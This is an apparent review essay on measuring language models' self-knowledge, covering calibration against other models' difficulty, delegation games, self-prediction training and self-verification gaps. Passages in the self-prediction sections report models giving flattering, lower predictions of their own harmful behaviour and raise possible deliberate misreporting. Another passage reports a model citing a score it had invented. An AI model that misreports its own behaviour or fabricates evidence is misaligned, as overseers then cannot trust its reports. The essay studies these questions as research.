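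Yes/no answers are hard to compare because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions by difficulty in exactly the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest 30 and the other to the easiest 70. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.43, even though the second model is the one answering yes in every disagreement. Tetrachoric correlation allows for this difference by assuming that a model answers yes when a hidden score with a bell-shaped distribution passes a cutoff, which can differ between models. It estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, which would be 1 in this example.

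Factor analysis then measures how much of the pattern in these correlations a single shared ranking can explain. The strongest factor accounted for 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. LegalBench had two factors of similar strength, at 36% and 31%, so a single ranking describes it less well. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

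If models really do fail on the same questions, accurate self-knowledge will produce a shared confidence ranking. One factor also explained about 68% of the variance in which SQuAD questions models got right. But the confidence ranking matched the correctness ranking poorly. On SQuAD they correlated at 0.59 over all questions, and at 0.23 once Moran and Whiting kept only questions where 10% to 90% of models succeeded and 10% to 90% said yes. On Omni-MATH the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing the easiest and hardest questions weakens almost any correlation with difficulty, so some drop was inevitable, but much of the agreement came from questions that nearly every model could answer or nearly none could.

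### When two models disagree

The more direct test is what Moran and Whiting call pairwise calibration. For each question, it compares the difference in two models' confidence with the difference in their results. Here are four questions on which two imaginary models disagree about whether they can answer:

| Question | A's confidence | B's confidence | A's result | B's result | Did the more confident model do better? |
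| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | wrong | right | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | right | right | tie |
| 4 | no | yes | wrong | wrong | tie |

The score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.67. If A had got question 2 right and B had got it wrong, τ would be 0.

A related formula shows why this measures self-knowledge. Let c be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance between the two differences is

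$$\text{Cov}(c_A-c_B,\;y_A-y_B)=\bigl[\text{Cov}(c_A,y_A)+\text{Cov}(c_B,y_B)\bigr]-\bigl[\text{Cov}(c_B,y_A)+\text{Cov}(c_A,y_B)\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's results. If confidence reflects only how hard the questions are for both models, and the two models are equally able and equally confident, the brackets cancel.

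They very nearly did, with an average τ of 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Moran and Whiting also calculated what τ would be if each model's confidence were still linked to its own success but the two models' questions no longer matched, which removes the last bracket. The real τ was well below this on every benchmark except MATH, so most of what a model's confidence indicated about its own results also applied to the other model.

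Even the small remainder could come from differences in overall ability. If B is both stronger than A and more likely to say yes, then on moderately difficult questions B will say yes and succeed while A says no and fails. This produces a positive τ even though both models rank the questions the same way. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

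They also compared a model's judgement of itself, averaged over 20 repetitions, with the consensus of all the models' single answers. The consensus predicted that model's successes better in six of seven cases and practically tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the consensus had an AUROC of 0.75 and the model's own judgement 0.62. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because averaging over many models removes errors peculiar to each one. A model's own judgement could be less accurate than the consensus and still add information the consensus lacks.

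### Solving the problem to find out

On MATH, τ stayed positive even between models of similar accuracy. The effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model (median τ = 0.129). Pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary models showed no significant effect. The difference arises because reasoning models tend to solve a problem when asked only whether they could.

Moran and Whiting don't count it as metacognition when a model solves a problem to find out whether it can, because the model is using the ability it should be judging. There are good practical reasons for their view. Solving the problem takes as much work as answering, so it can't help a model decide where to spend its effort. An agent also can't make a trial run of a purchase or a month-long project.

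On the other side, a forecast that a model makes by trying to answer the question still counts as self-modelling, because self-modelling can use any mechanism. The attempt depends on the model's own abilities rather than on what is hard for models in general. People similarly check whether they remember a song by starting to sing it. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on the model has no reason to care how it made the forecast.

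But this confidence comes after an attempt, so a study shouldn't report it as confidence beforehand. The attempt also isn't enough by itself, because the model has to detect when an attempt has failed.

The lack of a signal between two reasoning models is also ambiguous. Moran and Whiting expected it because they thought both models were computing rather than introspecting. But if each model tried the problem and reported accurately on its attempt, differences in confidence should still match differences in results. The models may have rarely noticed their failures, or two strong models may differ on too few MATH problems for an effect to show.

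### The Delegate Game

When a model says whether it can do something, its answer may only reflect how assistants usually talk. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) therefore tested how models use their confidence. The idea comes from animal research, where an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model that can predict its own errors should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had identified those questions by asking each model all of them in a separate test. The 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, played with graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and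 a short-answer version.

A model might simply pass on questions that look hard. Ackerman controlled for this with partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what other variables can predict about each. With one control variable z, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If passing on a question correlates at 0.3 with failing it, and both correlate at 0.5 with the question's apparent difficulty, controlling for apparent difficulty reduces the 0.3 correlation to 0.07. Ackerman's controls included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. For models whose token probabilities were available, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the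 question right.

Many models still showed a significant effect, but few showed it on all four question sets. The highest partial correlation between the decision to answer and success in the earlier test was 0.3. The highest between the decision and the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities was nearly 0.5. Entropy is the more sensitive measure because it shows whether a model acted on its uncertainty, even when that uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly.

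More recent and more capable models generally did better, but the models differ in post-training as well as size. An interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed too rarely. Such habits can keep a model from benefiting from whatever self-knowledge it has. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

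Surface cues often predicted decisions at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the significant cues were linked to decisions in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at them. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choice by citing its score on the first 50 questions, although it had never seen that score. It invented a score of 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

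The game may also let a model pass without any self-monitoring. Possible answers compete with the option to pass when the model chooses its output, so it could pass simply because no candidate answer is strong. Ackerman tested a version in which the model first outputs only whether it will answer or pass, then sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

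The more serious gap is that none of the controls measures how often other models succeed. Human ratings are a poor substitute, since Bao and colleagues found that difficulty for people correlated with models' failure rates at only 0.35 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.54 on the other. A model could therefore do well in the Delegate Game, even after Ackerman's corrections, by recognising what is hard for language models in general. The entropy result has the same weakness, because the entropy of a model's repeated answers correlated at about 0.51 with other models' failures.

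### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. Models also change answers for no particular reason, so Ackerman measured how often they did so after a neutral message that their response had been lost. With n as that rate and g as the rate in the game, the score is

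$$\text{lift}=\frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game scores 0.375. The best models scored only about half the maximum.

Ackerman checked whether models could have succeeded by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded on both question sets in a way that none of these strategies could explain. However, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first, which is hard to reconcile with self-modelling, because a model that could predict its own answers should find the confident ones easiest to avoid. Ackerman also didn't test whether a second model could guess the rejected answer just as well, which it might if models tend to favour the same options.

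### Forecasts by another model

Xiao and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for correctness. They found that, among models with about 8 billion parameters, one model could forecast another's success about as well as the other could forecast its own. The same was true of models roughly nine times as large. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to forecast, from the question alone, which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama forecast its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%.

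Those percentages prove little by themselves, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always forecasting success would score about the same. AUROC is more informative:

| Forecaster | Qwen2.5-72B's success | Llama3-70B's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

The average is 0.755 when a model forecasts itself and 0.743 when it forecasts the other, an advantage of about 0.01. Comparing averages controls for one model being a better forecaster or easier to forecast. The same calculation for the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B gives nearly the same advantage. With about 3,500 test questions, a difference this small could be due to chance. There is no sign in these two pairs that self-knowledge grows with scale.

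When the forecasters also saw the answer, a forecaster's ability mattered more than whether the answer was its own. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama judged its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. It was then better at judging its own answers than a version trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. Part of the gain may come from having more examples, but the result shows that other models' graded answers can help a model judge its own.

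Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these can hide real self-knowledge. Their three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Llama's internal activity can be used to predict whether Llama will succeed, the same prediction will usually be right for Qwen, so Qwen's private information about itself adds little to the average score.

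Researchers trained probes on each model's activity while it read the question, before it answered. Across all questions, a model's own activity predicted its success about as well as another model's activity did. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activity had a small but consistent advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would fit a signal from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

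The selection exaggerates this advantage. On questions where the two models' results differ, any signal of Llama's success in Llama's activity predicts the wrong result for Qwen. With Qwen3-32B added to the comparison, Gemma-2-9B's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034 in AUROC, which closed 6.8% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. That implies scores of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the outside one, both close to guessing. The result is still evidence of some private information, because if activity reflected only shared difficulty, neither model's probe should have a consistent advantage. Qwen3-32B's advantage was smaller, at 0.022, although it is the larger model.

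The evidence from stated confidence is similarly weak. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models were slightly more confident about obscure subjects when they knew the particular fact (r = 0.134, or about 2% of the variance). Within this group, confidence did not vary with how obscure the subject was. But the comparison doesn't show whether other models knew the same facts.

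### Why the studies disagree, and what would decide

The headline numbers are further apart than the findings. Ackerman's 0.3 is the highest of 68 combinations of model and question set, while Moran and Whiting's 0.037 is an average over all pairs of models on one benchmark. The studies also measure different signals and apply different controls:

| Study | Signal | What it controls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
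| Moran and Whiting | One stated yes or no | Other models' confidence and success |
| Ackerman | A choice to answer or pass | Surface cues and human difficulty |
| Xiao and colleagues | A probability, after training | Another model's forecast |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Internal activity, read by a probe | Another model's activity |

A model that is 95% sure of one answer and 55% sure of another may say yes to both, so a yes-or-no verdict can lose information about its confidence. Moran and Whiting found signs of such a loss in the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts. On LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own judgements had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A simple classifier reached 0.79 when trained on features of that reasoning, such as its length and hedging words, and on features of the question. The question's features alone gave 0.66, so the reasoning held information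 about success that was missing from the verdict.

A model's choices may reveal more than its statements do. In most of Ackerman's comparisons, decisions in the Delegate Game followed the model's entropy more closely than its stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less closely. A null result for stated yes/no confidence therefore doesn't rule out self-knowledge that a choice or a graded signal would reveal. But a positive result in the Delegate Game doesn't establish self-knowledge unless shared difficulty is controlled for. Findings also conflict for behaviour other than correctness, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no advantage for self-prediction and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports one.

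A deciding experiment would combine Ackerman's choices with Moran and Whiting's control. Every model would answer every question many times, so that its success rate is known, and would play the Delegate Game with no room to work out the answer first. The experimenters would also record a graded confidence for each question. For models A and B, they could then fit

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y_A=1)}{\Pr(y_A=0)}=\alpha+\beta\,d(x)+\gamma\,c_A(x)+\delta\,c_B(x)$$

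where d(x) is the success rate of all the other models on question x, and c_A and c_B are the two models' confidences on a common scale. The coefficient γ is what A's confidence adds once difficulty is known, and δ is what B's adds.

The equation has to include B's confidence because d(x) will never measure difficulty perfectly. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of problems but only 0.52 on the other. A's confidence could therefore appear to add information just because it captures difficulty that d(x) misses. B's confidence would capture that too, so the evidence for self-knowledge is that γ is larger than δ. The experimenters would also have to swap the roles of A and B, since A might just be the better judge of difficulty.

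The test needs many questions on which the models' results differ, because self-knowledge can't improve a prediction where all models behave alike. For this reason, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies behaviour more broadly, starts by estimating how much of it is specific to each model. To connect the result to scaling, the experimenters would repeat the test on models of several sizes with the same training. If larger models gain a self-model, the gap between γ and δ should widen with size. If they only get better at judging difficulty, both models' confidences should become better predictors while the gap stays near zero.

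## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Asking a model to predict whether its answers will be correct is an imperfect test of self-knowledge, because a model that firmly believes something false can't foresee its mistake, however well it knows its own habits. A general self-model should also be able to predict the many behaviours that aren't scored as correct or incorrect, such as whether the model would use a loop in a program or give in to a user who insists it is wrong.

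### Two models trained on the same records

The first strong positive result came from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked for one property of the reply it would give, such as the second letter. If the model would reply "Togo", the right prediction is "o". They also asked whether a number it gave would be even, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt. The model had to predict without writing out its reasoning.

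They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model on six datasets that neither had trained on. If the records were all that mattered, the first model should have had no consistent advantage. These are the accuracies for one pair:

| Predictor | Llama 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
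| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, by about 15 percentage points on average. Because both models had this advantage, it can't come from one being the better predictor overall. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

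Two further tests make memorised self-descriptions an unlikely explanation. The first measured how well models predicted the probabilities of their own behaviour, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely reply. For example, a model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% should give a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". On an animal-naming task, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. In the second test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

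The ability was narrow. Before training, GPT-4o got only 32.6% right, barely better than always guessing the most common reply. Even after training, models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training also did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models tested, had only a 0.8-point advantage in predicting itself. Scale might explain this, but the models differ in much more than size.

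### How much there is to know

The 15-point advantage is surprising given the results on correctness, where a model predicted its own success hardly better than another model did. One likely reason for the difference is that models tend to fail on the same questions, but there is little reason for the second letters of their replies to match. A null result is therefore weak evidence unless the models behave differently.

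In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much model-specific behaviour there was to predict. They ran nine evaluations, covering factual accuracy, giving in to pushback, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, transferring the airline's customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They divided each evaluation into conditions. For pushback, each condition is an academic subject, and the model predicts how often it abandons a right answer in that subject when the user disagrees. Its score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

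Even a perfect predictor would not reach r = 1, because the measured rates come from limited samples. The highest correlation it could expect is the noise ceiling. If the true rates have variance σ² across conditions, and sampling adds an average variance of ε², the ceiling is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Suppose a model gives in 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between subjects, and the experimenter tests 20 questions per subject. Then σ² is 0.01, and ε² is (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.01)/20, which is also 0.01. The ceiling is 0.71, so a correlation of 0.35 is half the maximum possible. With 100 questions per subject, the ceiling would be 0.91. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceilings by simulation and drop any pairing of model and evaluation with a ceiling below 0.71, because the noise is then larger than the signal.

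They then correlate each model's measured rates with the average rates of the other models. If this correlation is r_pool, the model-specific share of the measurable variation is

$$\text{share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

With a ceiling of 0.8 and an r_pool of 0.6, the share would be 0.44. In the actual evaluations, the share ranged from about 0.04 for factual accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. These are upper limits because a model may have stable quirks that no self-model could report. They also depend on which other models are compared.

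A failure to find self-knowledge about factual accuracy is uninformative, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. The airline evaluation leaves far more to predict, but models saw only the start of an interaction that could run to 40 steps, so a poor prediction may just mean that the interaction was hard to foresee. Demographic bias is a better test, because its share was 0.76 and the model saw everything that determined its decision. Models predicted their own bias with r = 0.26, and did exactly as well when asked about AI agents in general.

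### Answers about AI in general

The same thing happened across the evaluations as a whole. These are average correlations with the model's measured behaviour:

| What the model was shown | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Showing models the items improved their predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the items shown, the difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). Giving models their own measured rates on other conditions raised self-prediction to 0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

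The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. But averaging gives that prediction the same unfair advantage as the consensus forecasts of correctness. It is fairer to use one model's answers at a time, and these correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general mainly made their predictions more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 points lower when models were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the items. On some evaluations, models predicted 0% for nearly every condition.

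The models may have known how they would behave but not reported it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. The model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never has to admit to a particular one. The correlation was 0.00 in tests of six smaller models on four evaluations. This makes concealment less likely, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

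### Frontier models compared with smaller ones

The twelve model entries were six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched off and at a low setting. The last column below shows how much better a model's answers fitted its own behaviour than that of the smaller models:

| Models | About itself, items shown | About AI agents in general, items shown | Advantage for own behaviour |
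| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller models | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Frontier, no reasoning | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Frontier, low reasoning | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Frontier models with reasoning predicted their own behaviour best, but they improved as much on the general question. The values in the last column did not rise, although they should have if scale had given the models a better self-model.

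This is weak evidence against an effect of scale, though. On the four evaluations used for the main comparison, frontier models' self-predictions from a description were 0.02 better than those of smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate gain is still possible. Across the twelve entries, these predictions also tended to be better in models with higher factual accuracy (r = 0.48), although a correlation this large could be due to chance. Some frontier models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, so they had no misbehaviour to predict. The models also came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

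Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the conflict with Binder and colleagues may come from a difference in the kind of prediction, though they haven't tested this directly. A model can work out its reply to a single prompt internally and then read off the reply's second letter. But no single reply shows how often the model gives in to pushback across a whole subject.

Training is another difference, so four models were also trained on records of their own behaviour. They learned to predict how much the wording of a question affected their tendency to answer yes. But the training also changed that tendency, by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 points in a Gemma model, so a model can learn to describe accurately how it behaved before this training.

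Training can also make behaviour more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. After training, all four models predicted their demographic bias better, but for three of them the average behaviour of other models also predicted it better. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on single replies, as in the earlier study, this shift towards typical behaviour accounted for essentially all of its improvement on demographic bias. The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o avoids the problem because both models had to predict the same behaviour, recorded after Llama was trained.

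### Nine kinds of question and one score

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested a wider range of predictions. They drew prompts from mathematics, programming, safety and social-bias datasets, measured what each model did, and asked it about its behaviour in a separate conversation. They scored the answers against a simple baseline that knows the model's overall habits but ignores the individual prompt:

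| Question to the model | Baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Would this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Commonest answer |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | Commonest answer |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | Commonest answer |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Average rate |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Average rate |
| How confident were you in your earlier answer? | Average rate |
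| How likely is your reply to have a certain feature? | Average rate |
| What would your full reply be? | Zero |
| Write an edit that would change your answer. | Zero |

A sensible general answer isn't enough to show that a model can predict its own behaviour, as one example shows. In a word problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked whether the note would change their answer, all three predicted that they would ignore it and trust the arithmetic. Only Claude's prediction was correct, because the note changed the most common answer for the other two.

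The skill score is the model's score minus the baseline's score. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer on 5 of 100 prompts. Always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, which is also the baseline's score, so the skill is 0. If the model correctly predicts three of the five changes and raises no false alarms, it scores 0.98 and its skill is 0.03.

Suppose another model's answer changes on 50 of the 100 prompts, and it also predicts 60% of the changes with no false alarms. It scores 0.80 against a baseline of 0.50, so its skill is 0.30. The two models are equally good at spotting changes, but the second has ten times the skill of the first. Subtracting the baseline removes unearned credit, but it also limits the first model's skill to 0.05. If larger models resist misleading edits more often, their skill could fall even if they know themselves just as well.

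The ranking of the 18 models tested did not simply follow general capability. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147 out of a nominal maximum of 1. On the yes/no question about edits, some smaller models had more skill than stronger frontier models, perhaps partly because their answers changed more often.

### Training and transfer

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward three open models for accurate predictions about themselves. The training prompts came from about 100 other datasets. Average skill rose in all three models, but two tasks account for most of it: writing out the full reply and proposing an edit, where the baseline is zero. Averaging the published scores for the other seven tasks gives a much less favourable picture:

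| Model | All nine tasks, before and after | Other seven tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007, 0.092 | −0.104, 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108, 0.120 | −0.013, −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080, 0.127 | −0.027, −0.001 |

On those seven tasks, training brought all three models up to about the level of the baseline. Their predictions may still have carried information, because the baseline uses each model's actual average behaviour, and a model with useful but badly calibrated predictions can score below it. Llama and Qwen both reached a skill of about 0.11 at choosing which edit would most affect their answer.

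The edit-writing task provides the least evidence about self-knowledge. In one training example, GPT-OSS-20B changed a question about a society's first annual exhibition into one about its second. That edit would change the response of almost any model that knew both answers.

Some of the improvement also came from better formatting, since the scoring program gave the worst score to any reply it couldn't read. More accurate predictions accounted for 38% of the gain in raw score for GPT-OSS-20B, 45% for Llama and 88% for Qwen, which had the smallest gain.

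Transfer between tasks was uneven. Training Llama only to identify the most influential part of a prompt raised its skill at choosing the most disruptive edit from −0.058 to 0.148, higher than the 0.068 reached by training directly on choosing edits. But training Llama to predict full replies lowered its skill on the yes/no question about edits from −0.107 to −0.145. Training models to predict how a judge would score their behaviour in a long conversation improved average skill in Llama and GPT-OSS-20B but reduced it in Qwen.

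The trained models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models could. After training on how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen3-8B predicted itself with a skill of 0.129, compared with 0.067 when GPT-OSS-20B predicted Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B also predicted itself better than Qwen predicted it, at 0.125 compared with 0.085. But Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

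### Accurate self-prediction and access to internal states

A model can predict its behaviour accurately without observing anything inside itself. It might rely on general knowledge of AI assistants, a description of itself learned in training, or a silent rehearsal of its reply. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a stronger sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the prompt alone, and the model must represent those states as its own. They argue that the advantage found by Binder and colleagues satisfies the first condition but not the second, because a model that only rehearses its reply would have the same advantage.

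Concept injection is the best-known attempt to test this stronger kind of introspection. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models, and the models sometimes detected that something had been added. The pattern wasn't in the prompt, so the first condition holds. But a model could succeed just by noticing that its state is unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. A simple detector of unusually strong internal activity, which nobody would call introspective, could also catch many injections.

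Researchers can test whether scaling improves self-modelling without settling any of this. Self-modelling can use any mechanism, so it is enough to compare models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they do, across models of different sizes. As with confidence, the comparison should also include other models' predictions and cover behaviour on which the models differ.

How far the ability carries over should depend on the mechanism. If a model relies on a memorised self-description, its predictions should fail once its behaviour changes. If it silently rehearses its reply, its predictions should stay accurate after the change but fail for replies too long to rehearse. Experimenters can test for both patterns without examining the model's internals, by altering its behaviour or lengthening its replies and then asking it to predict itself again.

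## Checking answers compared with producing them

Even if a model can't predict what it will write, it may be able to recognise a mistake once it has written one. This is the idea behind the criterion that a model should check its answers at least as accurately as it produces them. But a model can meet this criterion just by approving everything it writes.

If a model approves every answer it gives, and 80% of those answers are right, its verification accuracy is also 80%, even though it rejects none of the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy reveals this failure because it averages the share of right answers that the model approves and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Here it is (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

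The criterion can also fail a good checker. Let a be the generation accuracy, T the share of right answers that the model approves, and F the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

$$\text{verification accuracy}=aT+(1-a)(1-F)$$

This is at least a exactly when (1 − a)(1 − F) ≥ a(1 − T), which means that the model rejects at least as many wrong answers as right ones. An accurate model has few wrong answers to reject, so a handful of mistaken rejections can make it fail. Here are three ways in which a model with 80% accuracy might check its answers:

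| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Verification accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy of approved answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Moderate | 85% | 20% | 84% | 82.5% | 94% |
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 75% | 82.5% | 98% |

The strict checker fails the criterion, although nearly all the answers it approves are right. A model with 30% accuracy would pass even if it approved or rejected answers at random with equal probability.

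*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) removes the free credit by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more likely verdict. The model that approves everything then scores zero. But the strict checker scores −0.05, so the correction doesn't solve the other problem. The paper uses balanced accuracy for its main results.

### Measures that require telling answers apart

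Balanced accuracy works for yes/no verdicts, and AUROC works for graded confidence in the model's own answers. Both can be misleading if the answers belong to different questions, because a model could score well by approving its answers to easy-looking questions and rejecting the rest.

Accuracy after self-selection tests whether a model can judge its own answers, not just the question. The model writes several answers to each question and picks one, and only the chosen answer counts. A model that judges by the question alone has no reason to prefer one of its answers to another, so it does no better than picking at random.

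The generation-verification gap applies the same idea to filtering. Let aₓ be the share of a model's answers to question x that are right, and let bₓ be the share that are right among the answers that pass the model's own check. Averaging over questions,

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,b_x-a_x\,],\qquad \text{relative gap}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{b_x-a_x}{1-a_x}\right]$$

Suppose a model answers one question ten times and gets it right six times. It then approves five of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% across all ten answers and 83% across the approved ones, so the gap is 23 percentage points. The largest possible gap is 40 points, so the relative gap is 58%. The gap is zero if the model approves every answer or judges by the question alone.

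### How the gap changes with pretraining compute

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of how this gap changes with scale. It covered base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and left out post-trained models to avoid confounding the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The judgments covered only the final answer, so sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer counted as wrong.

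They compared several ways of checking. A model could give a probability that the answer was correct, write a short justification followed by a score or a yes/no verdict, or compare answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. With some of these methods, including scores from 1 to 10, they found that the relative gap rose with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend. These are the results for the Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K's word problems, keeping answers with a score of at least 8. The last column, which is not in the study, divides the relative gap by accuracy:

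| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap | Relative gap ÷ accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 0.14 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 0.10 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 0.13 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | 0.12 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 0.20 |

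The relative gap rises at every step except from 4 to 7 billion parameters. But it can rise even if the checking doesn't improve. For a single question, the definitions above give

$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{a(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

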